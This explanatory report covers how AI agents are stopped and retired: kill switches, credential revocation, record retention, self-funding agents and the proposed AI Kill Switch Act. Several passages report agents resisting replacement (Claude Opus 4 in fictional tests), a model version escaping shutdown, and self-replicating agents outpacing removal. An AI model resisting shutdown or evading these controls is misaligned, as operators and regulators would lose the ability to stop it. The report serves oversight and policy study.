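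In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job gets an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks that identifier with Control Room before producing any output. Once someone cancels the job, Control Room refuses further requests. A cancellation can take up to 35 seconds to work because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused. Any job that involves agents also needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe to run.

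Control Room's check is separate from the job's own code, so a badly written job can't bypass it by ignoring a stop command. As CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, the job's other processes may keep running without the model, so an operator would still need to deal with pending actions. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results or figures on false alarms. Without the false-alarm figures, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's staff face the alarm fatigue described above.

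The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. OpenAI's August targets allowed up to 30 minutes to notify staff and another 30 for them to rule out a false alarm, so a stop could take about an hour. In that time the battery agent could discharge 10 MWh, half the battery's capacity. A process this slow may suit research jobs in a well-isolated environment, but an agent that controls money or equipment also needs fixed limits that act immediately.

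Outside evaluators now have a larger role. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. As ITPro describes them, the agreements provide for access and published findings but don't let any evaluator stop a training run or block a restart.

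## What should be kept, and what revoked, when an agent is terminated?

An operator should revoke everything that lets the agent act, hand over its duties, and keep a sealed record of what it did. In a planned retirement, the operator can hand over the duties first and cancel the agent's keys last, but in an emergency the operator has to cancel the keys first and then work out what the agent had promised.

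### A planned retirement

AWS recommends marking an agent as "deprecated" before removing it. During this stage, nobody connects anything new to the agent, and the operator searches for other systems that depend on it. A script, rather than a checklist, should then release the agent's resources, revoke its permissions, update the registry and notify the dependent systems.

Suppose the battery company plans to replace its agent on 31 March (the details are invented).

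1. On 1 March, the agent stops making commitments that run past the end of the month and lists the ones it already has. An employee compares the list with the records of the market, the bank and the suppliers. She finds a contract, missing from the list, to deliver 5 MWh every evening until the end of June.
2. From 10 March, the successor runs alongside the agent without live keys, and staff compare their decisions.
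3. The company assigns every duty to the successor or to a named person. The delivery contract binds the company, so the successor can simply carry it out. If the company were selling the battery, it would have to buy the power back or get the other party's consent to transfer the contract.
4. On 31 March, the gateway switches from the old agent to the successor. Staff recreate the alarms that are still needed, delete the old ones and cancel the agent's keys.
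5. A colleague checks that nothing restarts.

A check the day after termination would miss a job that runs once a year, such as an insurance payment. Someone might also restore an old server backup and bring the agent back with it. The company should therefore block the agent's identifier permanently and set an alert for any attempt to use it. A person should keep control of the agent's mailbox for a year or so, because suppliers will keep writing to it and it can receive password-reset links for accounts that nobody listed.

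### An emergency termination

In an emergency, the operator follows the stopping order given earlier. The table shows how the rest of the work differs.

| Task | Planned retirement | Emergency termination |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | The successor takes over before the agent stops | A simple program or a person takes over at once |
| Positions | The company runs them down or hands them over | Staff compare records, then freeze, hedge or close |
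| Credentials | Staff cancel them after the handover | Staff cancel them right after closing the gateway |
| Scheduled jobs | Staff move them one by one | Staff disable them all, then recreate the necessary ones |
| The agent's own list of promises | A useful starting point | Possibly false or incomplete |
| Evidence | Staff copy it after the last action | Staff copy it before any repair |

It is important to copy the evidence before deleting a suspect note, because the note may explain the failure. For high-risk AI systems in the EU, the European Commission's *Article 73* forbids the provider (roughly, the developer) from altering the system during an investigation in ways that could affect later study of the causes without first informing the authorities. The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if someone died. The law firm Freshfields notes that the limit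 is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Cancelling orders can also create a legal problem. *Regulation (EU) No 1227/2011* (EUR-Lex, 2011), known as REMIT, requires a company to publish price-sensitive information about its facilities, including unplanned outages of storage. Using such information to cancel an earlier order counts as insider trading. One 10 MW battery is probably too small to affect prices, but the company's 40 sites could total 400 MW. If it has to shut them all down, it should have an outage notice ready to publish before it cancels the orders. If a fallback program keeps the batteries running, there may be no outage to report.

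REMIT exempts some purchases that cover a sudden physical loss. The exemption names electricity producers and gas storage operators but not battery operators, so the company should ask a lawyer before an emergency whether it qualifies.

### Credentials that nobody cancelled

No one seems to have published a count of the working credentials that retired agents leave behind. AWS warns about the problem but gives no figures and doesn't explain how it knows. The warning is still credible, because AWS is a cloud provider and sees many customers' systems. A good study would use the records of the services that issue credentials, because managers can't report ones they have forgotten in a survey.

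An operator can make this count itself. In slides published by NIST, the US standards institute, Saul (2026), who manages AWS's customer incident response team, advises listing an AI system's execution roles, API keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before any incident. The operator can then compare the list with its registry, as it would to find unlisted copies. Suppose, with invented figures, that the battery company finds 400 credentials, that 36 belong to no current instance, and that 9 of those 36 were used in the past month. Those 9 are the most urgent, because a forgotten program or an intruder may be using them. The company can revoke the other 27 with less risk of interrupting anything.

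### What to do with each kind of state

Four groups have conflicting interests in what is kept. Investigators want everything preserved exactly as it was when the fault occurred. Regulators require certain records to be kept for a fixed time. The people who run the battery need a working successor by this evening and may be willing to overwrite the old notes to get one. People whose details appear in the notes may want those details deleted, and data-protection law often supports them.

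Much of this conflict comes from using one copy for everything. The company can instead make a sealed archive and a separate extract for the successor. A sealed record is encrypted and read-only, and contains no live keys. Only named people can open it, and the system logs each time they do. The table applies this to the battery agent. The five-year periods are a suggestion based on REMIT, which does not require the company to keep all of these records.

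| State | What to do | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished tasks and obligations | Transfer | Until someone completes or closes each one | The company still owes them |
| Memory | Seal a full copy and transfer a reviewed extract | Five years, except personal data with no further purpose | It helps explain past trades |
| Instructions, limits and tools | Seal every version | Five years | They show what the agent was allowed to do |
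| Logs and approvals | Seal | Five years | Investigators need the sequence of events |
| Scheduled jobs | Seal a list and destroy the jobs | Destroy them the same day | A job could restart the agent |
| Credentials | Destroy, but seal a list of them without the secrets | Destroy them at once | A working key is a way back in |
| Spare checkpoints and test copies | Destroy after verifying the archive | About a month | They can run again and may hold personal data |

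### How long the law requires records to be kept

The AI Act retention periods below come from the European Commission's *Article 26* and from *Article 18*. ESMA reproduces the EU rule on orders in financial instruments, and *High-frequency algorithmic trading technique and final provisions* contains the rule for high-frequency traders. The US broker rule, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, and the swaps rule are both in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

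| Who | Which records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using high-risk AI in the EU | Automatic logs under their control | Six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it |
| Providers of high-risk AI in the EU | Technical documentation | 10 years from when the system goes on the market or into service |
| Companies trading EU wholesale energy by algorithm | Strategies, limits, risk controls and tests | Five years |
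| EU investment firms | All orders and transactions, with client identity | Five years |
| EU high-frequency traders | Details of every order | Five years from submission |
| US brokers and dealers | Main ledgers | Six years |
| US brokers and dealers | Business communications | Three years |
| US firms dealing in swaps | Most records of each swap | Until it ends, plus five years |

The battery company falls under the energy row, but its agent is probably outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, as explained earlier. A company that builds a high-risk agent and puts it into service under its own name is also the agent's provider. If it put the agent into service in January 2028, it would have to keep the documentation until January 2038, even if it retired the agent in 2031. Financial institutions keep the logs required by the AI Act with their other regulatory records.

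Six months of logs may not be enough to explain a slow change in an agent's behavior. If the company deletes each log after six months, an auditor in December can't see the May trades from which the agent learned a bad habit. The company can avoid this by keeping the logs for as long as it keeps the trading records.

US brokers have to keep certain records of their risk controls for three years after they stop using those controls, so terminating an agent can start the three-year period. Their electronic storage must either be impossible to erase or log every change and deletion in enough detail to recreate the original. That would be a good standard for any agent's memory, since the agent edits it constantly.

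The next section covers the preservation duties in the AI Kill Switch Act.

### A deletion request against a trading record

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep personal data only for as long as a legitimate purpose requires, but sets no fixed period. Suppose an investment firm's agent traded shares for a private client. Two years after her last order, the firm terminates the agent, and she asks the firm to delete everything about her. The firm normally has one month to reply.

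The firm has to keep records of her orders and identity for another three years. The GDPR's right to deletion has an exception for data that an organisation is legally required to process, and PwC's *MIFID2 and GDPR* identifies legal obligation as the most relevant basis for keeping trading records. The firm also has to keep her messages about those orders. According to SteelEye's *GDPR vs MiFID II (Record-Keeping vs. Personal Data Protection)*, firms keep such messages for at least five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks.

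The agent also wrote a note: "Client is getting divorced and sells when prices fall." The trading rules don't clearly require keeping this note, so the firm should normally delete it. The firm could keep the note if it needed it for a legal claim, for example because the client complained that the agent sold her shares too early. The note might then be the best evidence of why the agent sold them.

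The firm also has to delete any copies of the note in summaries, search indexes, checkpoints and the successor's memory. If the firm can't edit an old backup, it can keep a list of deletions and apply them whenever it restores that backup. If the firm trained a model on her messages, deleting them doesn't remove what the model learned, so the firm may have to retrain it. The firm should then tell her what it has kept, why and until when. The successor shouldn't have access to records that the firm keeps only for regulators.

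### Reconstructing a decision

Suppose an investigator wants to know why the battery agent sold its reserve at 17:42 on 9 February. She needs:

- the exact model version and its settings
- the instructions and other text the model received, word for word
- the agent's memory at 17:42, and which entries the harness retrieved from it
- the outputs of its tools, such as the price and charge level it received, even if someone later corrected them
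- any approval, including who gave it and what information that person had
- the versions of the harness and the gateway.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. A log of only the final order would show what the agent did but not why. The model's written reasoning helps, but it may leave out something that influenced the decision.

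Even with all these records, a replay may produce a different action. Models usually choose each word partly at random. Turning this off doesn't guarantee identical results, because computers round after each step, and a server may add the same numbers in a different order when it is also handling other requests. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two words are almost equally likely, a difference this small can change which one the model chooses, and everything that follows. The developer may also have withdrawn the model, or changed it without changing its name.

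The investigator can instead use the audit method described earlier and replay the moment many times, with and without a suspect note. Suppose the agent sells the reserve in 31 of 50 replays (62%) with the note and in 2 of 50 (4%) without it (invented figures). If the note never prevents a sale, it causes about (62 − 4) / 62, or 94%, of the sales in the replays that include it. The note was therefore very probably a cause of the real sale, though the replays can't prove that it was.

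Operators may shut down more than they have to if they can't work out why an agent failed. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that existing incident-response frameworks don't adequately handle AI decisions whose reasons nobody can observe, which could lead to excessive system-wide suspensions.

### What a successor should inherit

A successor that receives the old memory may inherit the fault that led to its predecessor's termination. Lu advises reviewing any saved state before reusing it, and the experiments described earlier on inherited notes and histories support this. An operator can transfer all of the memory, a reviewed extract, or none of it.

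Suppose the old memory contains 1,000 notes, 10 of them harmful, and a reviewer catches 90% of harmful notes (invented figures).

| Choice | Harmful notes passed on, on average | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full transfer, no review | 10 | The fault probably continues |
| Full transfer after review | 1 | A person has to read 1,000 notes |
| Reviewed extract of 100 notes | 0.1 | The successor loses some useful lessons |
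| Fresh start | 0 | The successor has to learn everything again |

The extract works better than reviewing the whole memory because it starts empty and includes only what the successor needs. The calculation assumes that harmful notes are as common in the extract as in the rest of the memory. If the agent was terminated for a known fault, the operator can make them less common by leaving out every lesson on that subject. The battery company could pass on the note about cabinet 7 and the suppliers' contact details but nothing about when to sell.

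Obligations have to transfer whatever the company decides about memory, even if the successor starts fresh. A fresh start also leaves in place any fault that comes from the model, the instructions or the way the company measures success, so it may be less safe than it sounds. For most retirements, a reviewed extract of the memory seems the best choice. Staff can still use the sealed memory to test the successor on situations in which its predecessor failed.

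### Wallet keys

The usual rule of destroying credentials can be expensive for an ordinary blockchain account, because nobody can ever move the money without the secret key. But if someone keeps the key, anyone who steals it can take whatever the account holds.

The operator should first move everything to a new account whose key the agent never had. Moving a token usually costs a fee in the blockchain's own currency, so the operator should move that currency last. The operator also has to look for assets on other blockchains, deposits locked until a later date, and standing permissions that let other programs spend from the account. Cancelling those permissions usually requires the old key.

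An empty account can still receive money. A customer may pay the old address a year later, and the operator cannot block the payment. It is better to store the old key securely offline than to destroy it, unless the operator is sure that no more payments or refunds will arrive. If a copy of the agent or an intruder may also have the key, the operator should watch the account and move any new money immediately, though whoever else has the key may take it first.

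The new account can require signatures from any two of three keys held by different people. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of loss and a 2% chance of theft (invented figures), and that these events are independent. The owner loses access only if at least two keys are lost:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The same calculation gives about a 0.1% chance that a thief gets two keys. Both risks are much lower than with one key. The agent should hold none of the three. If the agent has only a limited key to a smart contract, the owner can just remove that key, as described earlier.

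### Preserving retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of those it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives four reasons why retiring models has drawbacks:

- Some models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence and took harmful actions if it had no other option.
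- Some users value a particular model.
- Researchers still have things to learn from old models.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and records its preferences, without promising to act on them. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model is still available to paying users, and others can apply for API access. The company doesn't promise this for every model, because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it keeps available.

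Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights costs little to keep and leaves later choices open, but Anthropic presents no test of whether it makes models less likely to resist replacement. The promise is also of limited help in an operator's investigations, because investigators can't use weights they can't run. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says only that the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. An operator should therefore run any replays it needs before the model's retirement date.

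A model's weights also don't contain an agent's memory, unless someone trained the model on it. If the battery company deleted its agent's files, Anthropic could restore the model years later, but the note about cabinet 7 would still be gone.

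## Who can stop an agent if its operator cannot or will not?

Outside companies can stop most agents without the operator's help, because an agent usually depends on them for its model, server and money. The hardest agent to stop would be one that runs a freely downloadable model on machines nobody is watching, and the main US bill on shutting down AI would not cover it.

An operator may be unable to stop an agent because it has lost the passwords or gone out of business, or it may refuse because the agent is profitable. Suppose the battery company goes bankrupt and its staff leave while the agent is still trading. A court can appoint an administrator, who takes control of the company's accounts and asks the market, the bank and the hosting company to close them. Even without an administrator, the host will eventually shut down the server because nobody is paying for it. This agent is fairly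 easy to stop because everything it uses belongs to a company that someone legally controls. Some developers are trying to build agents that don't depend on such a company.

### Agents that pay their own bills

Automaton, released by Conway Research in February 2026, is software for an agent that pays for its own computing. According to a copy of its README from that month, the agent first creates a wallet on the Ethereum blockchain and uses it to open an account with Conway Cloud, the company's hosting service. Its creator gives it a starting instruction. From then on, the agent chooses its own work and pays for servers and model use in stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar.

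As its balance falls, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. When the balance is almost gone, it does little except look for income, and at zero it stops. A successful agent can rent another server, put money in a new wallet and start a "child" agent there with its own instructions. It can also edit its own code, apart from some protected files. One of these contains three laws, the first of which forbids harming people even if the agent would otherwise run out of money. Protecting the file keeps the agent from rewriting the laws but doesn't ensure that the model obeys them.

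The README calls Automaton the first AI that can "earn its own existence" without a human. This is a claim about the design, and the README includes no financial records showing that any agent has earned more than it spent. It also lists a command that lets the creator add money.

The agents also depend heavily on Conway. A post on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange OKX reports that Conway Cloud is closed source and sends the agents' model requests through its own server, which holds the keys to the models. If so, Conway could cut off every agent on its service at once, and a model's developer could do the same by cutting off Conway.

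### Has any agent supported itself?

No reliable public evidence shows that an agent has earned enough to cover its own costs for long. *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned* (samiopenlife, 2026), one of the more detailed accounts, is from a blog that presents itself as the work of an AI agent. It reports costs of $30 a day and income of about 63 cents a day, so the agent would have had to earn 47 times as much to break even. Nobody seems to have checked the figures, but such a large loss is unlikely to be made up.

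Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* relays a more flattering claim that a Japanese project gave six agents $600 each, that five ran out of money, and that the sixth, nicknamed Sami, survived by working like a freelancer. If this is the same agent, as the name suggests, the blog contradicts the claim. The original $600 and the $50 of income fall $1,720 short of the $2,370 in costs, so someone must have supplied at least that much more.

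Other accounts are similar. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Fortune Cat claims to have run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours and to have $7.61 left, but these figures don't show where the money came from. On Product Hunt, the maker of a platform for self-funding agents reported that 13 of its 23 agents had already run out of money. One spent $11 a day on its model and lasted less than a week. The log of Build or Die (2026), apparently the same platform, includes an agent that used up its budget over 950 cycles of work without attracting any users. O'Brien's *Experiment shows AI models fail to run profitable radio stations autonomously* describes a test by Andon Labs in which four models each received $20 to run a radio station. None stayed profitable, though Gemini found a sponsor who paid $45.

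Most of this evidence is weak because it comes from the agents themselves or from people promoting a platform, and because the budgets were small. But the people with the most reason to publicise a profitable agent have not published accounts showing one.

Agents also waste money. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested agents that bought data with a blockchain wallet. When a seller asked them to pay again for data they already had, the agents paid in 52 of 108 encounters.

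However, an agent that isn't good at any job could still run for a long time on money from gifts, a lucky trade or theft. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own wallet, became known in 2024 as a crypto millionaire. At $30 a day, $1 million would keep an agent running for about 91 years.

### What a self-sovereign agent would need

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can sustain its own operation by acquiring and spending resources, without continuing human participation. It must be able to work without oversight, cover its own costs, move or copy itself between servers, and adapt when conditions change. The paper describes four levels of progress toward such an agent.

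| Level | What the agent can do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools, with a sponsor supplying accounts and money | Ending its process or cancelling its credentials |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its costs | Closing the server or account it runs on |
| 3 | Start copies on other servers | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Change its methods and code to get round countermeasures | Several organisations acting together, if anyone can |

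An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue covers the cost of model use, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. According to the accounts above, the known agents have wallets but are still at level 1.

At level 3, stopping an agent depends on outsiders removing copies faster than new ones appear. As an example with invented figures, suppose each copy starts another every two days on average, and hosts find and remove each copy after an average of four days. The number of copies then grows by 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per copy per day and doubles in just under three days. If hosts instead remove each copy after an average of one day, the number halves about every day and a half.

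Early action helps most. With the slower removal rate, a family that starts with one copy still has a 50% chance of dying out (0.25 / 0.5), because hosts may remove the first few copies before they multiply. For a family that starts with ten copies, the chance is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. These figures assume that hosts remove copies one at a time. If all the copies use one model account, the provider can disable the whole family by closing that account.

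Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility because wallets, automated hosting and ways to earn money online already exist. They admit that there is little evidence agents can earn money. In 2025, a leading agent completed only 2.5% of the projects in one freelance benchmark to a professional standard, though newer models may well do better. Other barriers are small errors that build up over long jobs, and changes an agent makes to itself that break something that used to work. Qu and colleagues also complain that no benchmark measured both revenue and costs. *Agent Money Benchmark* fills part of that gap by counting data fees and model use, though it tests buying rather than earning.

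Qu and colleagues think the main danger is that the need for income pushes an agent toward spam, fraud or other illegal work, even if its developer never intended this. The agent might also hire people for tasks software can't do. After it has been copied and changed over several generations, investigators could struggle to trace the harm to anyone. Giving the agent a limited legal identity might help, because a court could then fine it or seize its funds. But developers could then blame the agent for harm they had made possible, so Qu and colleagues would still hold people liable for harm they enable or profit from.

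Outside controls probably affect how common agents that their operators cannot or will not stop become, but can't prevent them entirely. This limit is a weak argument against the controls, because ten such agents would be much easier to investigate than 10,000.

### What outside companies can see and cut

The table shows who could act against an agent without its operator's consent. A company's service and privacy rules determine what it sees in practice.

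| Outside party | What it can usually see | What it can cut | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text sent to and from the model; the paying account | Access to the model | Programs already running; the agent, if it has another model |
| Cloud host | The account, running machines and network traffic | Servers and stored files | Copies on other hosts |
| Bank or payment network | Payer, recipient and amount | Payments and access to the balance | Prepaid services; other accounts |
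| Cryptocurrency exchange | The account holder, trades and withdrawals | Trading and conversion into ordinary money | Tokens in the agent's own wallet |
| Internet registrar | Who registered a domain name | The website and email addresses that use the name | The server itself, which may have other addresses |

The model provider is often best placed to notice a problem, because it handles the text where the agent plans its work. The host may see only an ordinary rented server. A registrar knows even less, but it can help by suspending the domain name if the agent takes customers' money through a fraudulent website.

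No single company sees all the services an agent depends on. If a victim reports a scam to the domain registrar, the registrar can suspend the domain name without knowing which server, model or wallet the agent uses, but the agent can then register another name. The companies would be more effective if they exchanged account details and acted within the same hour, before the agent could use its remaining money to replace what it had lost. This requires contacts and legal permission to share data, both of which take time to arrange during an emergency.

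Companies also need a reason to act. A host can usually suspend a customer for breaking its terms, but an agent that pays its bills and harms nobody may have broken none of them. If the operator refuses to stop an agent that is causing harm, a court order may be necessary, and the companies may be in different countries.

### Would losing access to money stop an agent?

Denton argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that withdrawing an agent's financial access could act as a kill switch. Denton works in payments at the Bank of England and wrote the post for its staff blog, Bank Underground, where contributors give their own views. Money greatly increases what an agent can do, because the agent can use it to hire people, buy computing power and advertise. Payments are also measurable, and most pass through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging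 systems. These firms already have to identify customers and block illegal transfers, so governments could extend the same duties to agents.

Denton suggests measures including registration of wallets that agents control, limits on the value or purpose of their payments, alerts for unusual transactions, and powers prepared in advance to cut agents off in high-risk situations. These measures have the advantage of being reversible. If the danger turns out to be smaller than feared, regulators can relax the limits, and access can be restored after a false alarm.

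Cutting off only an agent's income is a slow way to stop it. An agent with $600 in reserve and costs of $30 a day can run for another 20 days. Freezing the reserve as well leaves it only what it has already paid for.

The obvious way for an agent to avoid banks is to use cryptocurrency. Denton argues that most economic activity still uses ordinary money, so an agent needs an exchange to convert its tokens, and that even decentralised networks tend to develop a few dominant firms. This argument is strong for an agent that wants to buy a factory or employ many people, but weaker for one that only wants to keep running. Qu and colleagues list services that accept cryptocurrency for both model use and servers, so such an agent might never need a bank.

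The companies that issue the largest stablecoins can freeze an agent's tokens if they know which address holds them. An agent like Automaton, which pays in stablecoins, is therefore easier to cut off from its money than one that holds bitcoin.

Stolen accounts are harder to deal with. If an agent uses a stolen card or bank login, the identity check succeeds because the account belongs to a real person. The bank may notice unusual spending, as it does with human fraud, but freezing the account also locks out its owner. Someone who lends the agent an account causes a similar problem, except that nobody complains to the bank.

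Denton's proposal seems useful for limiting what agents can buy, but it can't be the only kill switch, because some agents could keep running without money. An agent that runs an open model on its own machine has no model bill to pay, and if it has broken into someone else's computer, it may have no bills at all. Experiments described earlier show that agents can install open models on deliberately vulnerable machines. When an agent is running on a computer it has broken into, the computer's owner or network provider has to cut it off.

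### Know your agent

Banks and exchanges must run "know your customer" checks before opening an account. In October 2026, the chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, raised the idea of "know your agent" checks.

A useful check would link each agent to a person or company responsible for it, state what the agent may do, and give it its own credential. The power market could then see that an order came from the battery agent at site 17, not just from the battery company. If that agent malfunctioned, the market could block it, leave the other 39 running, and phone the right engineer.

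An agent's identity doesn't by itself show who can stop it. Automaton registers each agent on a blockchain so that others can verify that messages come from the same key. This helps other agents recognise a trading partner, but the agent creates the key itself, and the registration need not name a legally responsible person whom a regulator could contact.

The main weakness of such checks is that an agent can avoid them by posing as a human customer. Registration might therefore cover only honest operators. Markets could encourage registration by giving registered agents faster access and higher limits, and by investigating unregistered accounts that behave like software. Smaller operators would bear some of the cost, and a badly designed register could expose which firms use agents and how.

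### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill on shutting down AI systems. The details below come from the text Lieu posted, which is dated 13 July.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It places duties only on companies that operate such a system, or a product that includes one, offer it to others as a service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through CISA, would have to update these definitions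 within 90 days of the bill becoming law and then every year, which could change the thresholds.

DHS would also have to issue rules that require covered companies to be able to:

- stop a model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS considers risky
- shut the system down.

When writing these rules, DHS would have to consider matching measures to how severe and immediate the risk is, though the bill does not require it to adopt this approach. A company might slow the model, disable one capability, suspend the model or shut it down, and might move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. DHS would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

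An order to act requires a "covered incident" outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

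If DHS determines that one of these has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, it can order the company to take proportionate action. The company must then preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of how the system operated), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. After that, DHS must verify compliance through an audit or inspection and report to Congress.

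The bill doesn't say how long the weights and telemetry must be kept. The duty to preserve them also applies to the covered company, not its customers, so it would still be up to the battery company to preserve its own agent's memory.

A company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. If DHS doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions, including failure to carry out an order. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would be hard to treat as a business cost.

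### The bill's prospects

The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives lists Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill as H.R. 9917. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed before the new Congress began in January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, it lapses and its sponsors have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Lieu's new position would help a reintroduced bill, but the shape of any AI legislation was still unclear at the start of December.

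### Arguments for and against the bill

The sponsors argue that AI systems now act as well as answer questions. CFO Dive reports that Lieu gave financial transactions and the control of transport as examples. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports his argument that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down a system that goes wrong. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* lists supporters including the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which both campaign on the dangers of AI.

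The strongest part of the bill seems to be the duty to maintain a tested way of stopping a model. A company that hasn't built one before an emergency can't obey an order quickly, however large the fine. The earlier OpenAI incidents, in which a kill switch failed and one model version escaped a shutdown, suggest that even leading developers need pressure to maintain a shutdown method that works.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes emergency orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text allows an order only after DHS determines that an incident has occurred. The graded measures may apply when there is a credible risk, but only as capabilities that companies must maintain.

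On the other hand, some of the bill's triggers are very broad. Denton mentions a journalist whose shopping agent bypassed its safeguards and spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him. That agent arguably pursued a goal its user did not intend, which might count as a loss of control under the bill. Any order would have to be proportionate, which would limit the consequences, but DHS would decide what is proportionate, and the company would have to obey while it appealed.

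Because of its exception for testing, the bill may not cover the kind of event that drew attention to it. The July attack began during a security test. The bill defines red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for weaknesses, as taking place in a controlled environment, so DHS could argue that the exception ended when the agents reached the internet. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, so a company could argue that the exception still applied. A clearer rule would end the exception as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test.

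### Would the bill reach a small self-funded agent?

The bill is aimed at large developers. It could still affect a small agent that depends on one of them, as the table shows.

| Agent | Would the bill reach it? |
|---|---|
| The battery agent, using a covered company's model | Indirectly, if the company cuts its access |
| A self-funded agent that buys access to the same model | Indirectly, if the company can identify its account |
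| An agent running an open model on a rented server | Probably not |
| An agent running an open model on a stolen machine | No |

Rep. Ted Lieu said the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to an article on his office's website, though the sponsors did not rule out covering them. The bill's text is a little less clear, because a large company that sells access to an open model could meet all the conditions. But an order to that company would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

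A law could cover the last two agents in the table only by placing duties on hosts, payment companies or network providers instead of developers. A duty on hosts to suspend an identified agent would apply regardless of the model's cost or the developer's revenue. It would need safeguards against false reports, since a competitor could claim that a legitimate business was a runaway agent.

### Harm to others who share the service

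Shutting down a widely used model stops every customer's agents, including those that work properly. Suppose agents at 400 battery sites, owned by different companies, use the same model, and each site is delivering 10 MW (invented figures) when a shutdown order cuts the model off without warning. If the agents adjust the output continuously and each site has the watchdog described earlier, the sites will begin to lower their output after 60 seconds and reach zero 30 seconds later. The grid would lose 4,000 MW in about a minute and a half, which is more than the sudden loss of about 3,000 MW that Continental Europe's grid holds fast reserves to cover.

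The watchdogs would have worked as intended at each site but endangered the grid as a whole. Operators could reduce this risk by having local controllers finish already scheduled deliveries, or by having sites reduce power at different times. Moving every customer to an earlier version of the model, as the bill suggests, would avoid the sudden loss, but all their agents could start behaving differently on the same evening.

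A narrow stop is usually the better first choice, as the earlier threshold formula shows. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a full shutdown would cost a model's customers $200 million and suspending one account would cost $10,000. Either would prevent $1 billion in damage if that account is the source of the danger. The full shutdown is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is above 200 / 1,200, or about 17%, while suspending the account is worthwhile above about 0.001%. A full shutdown makes more sense if the provider can't tell which account is responsible, or if the fault lies in the model itself.

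Disconnecting one customer's server in a data centre leaves other customers' servers running, while cutting power to the building could also stop a hospital's records or a payment service. A host that can identify and isolate a single customer can therefore act on weaker evidence than one that can only switch everything off.
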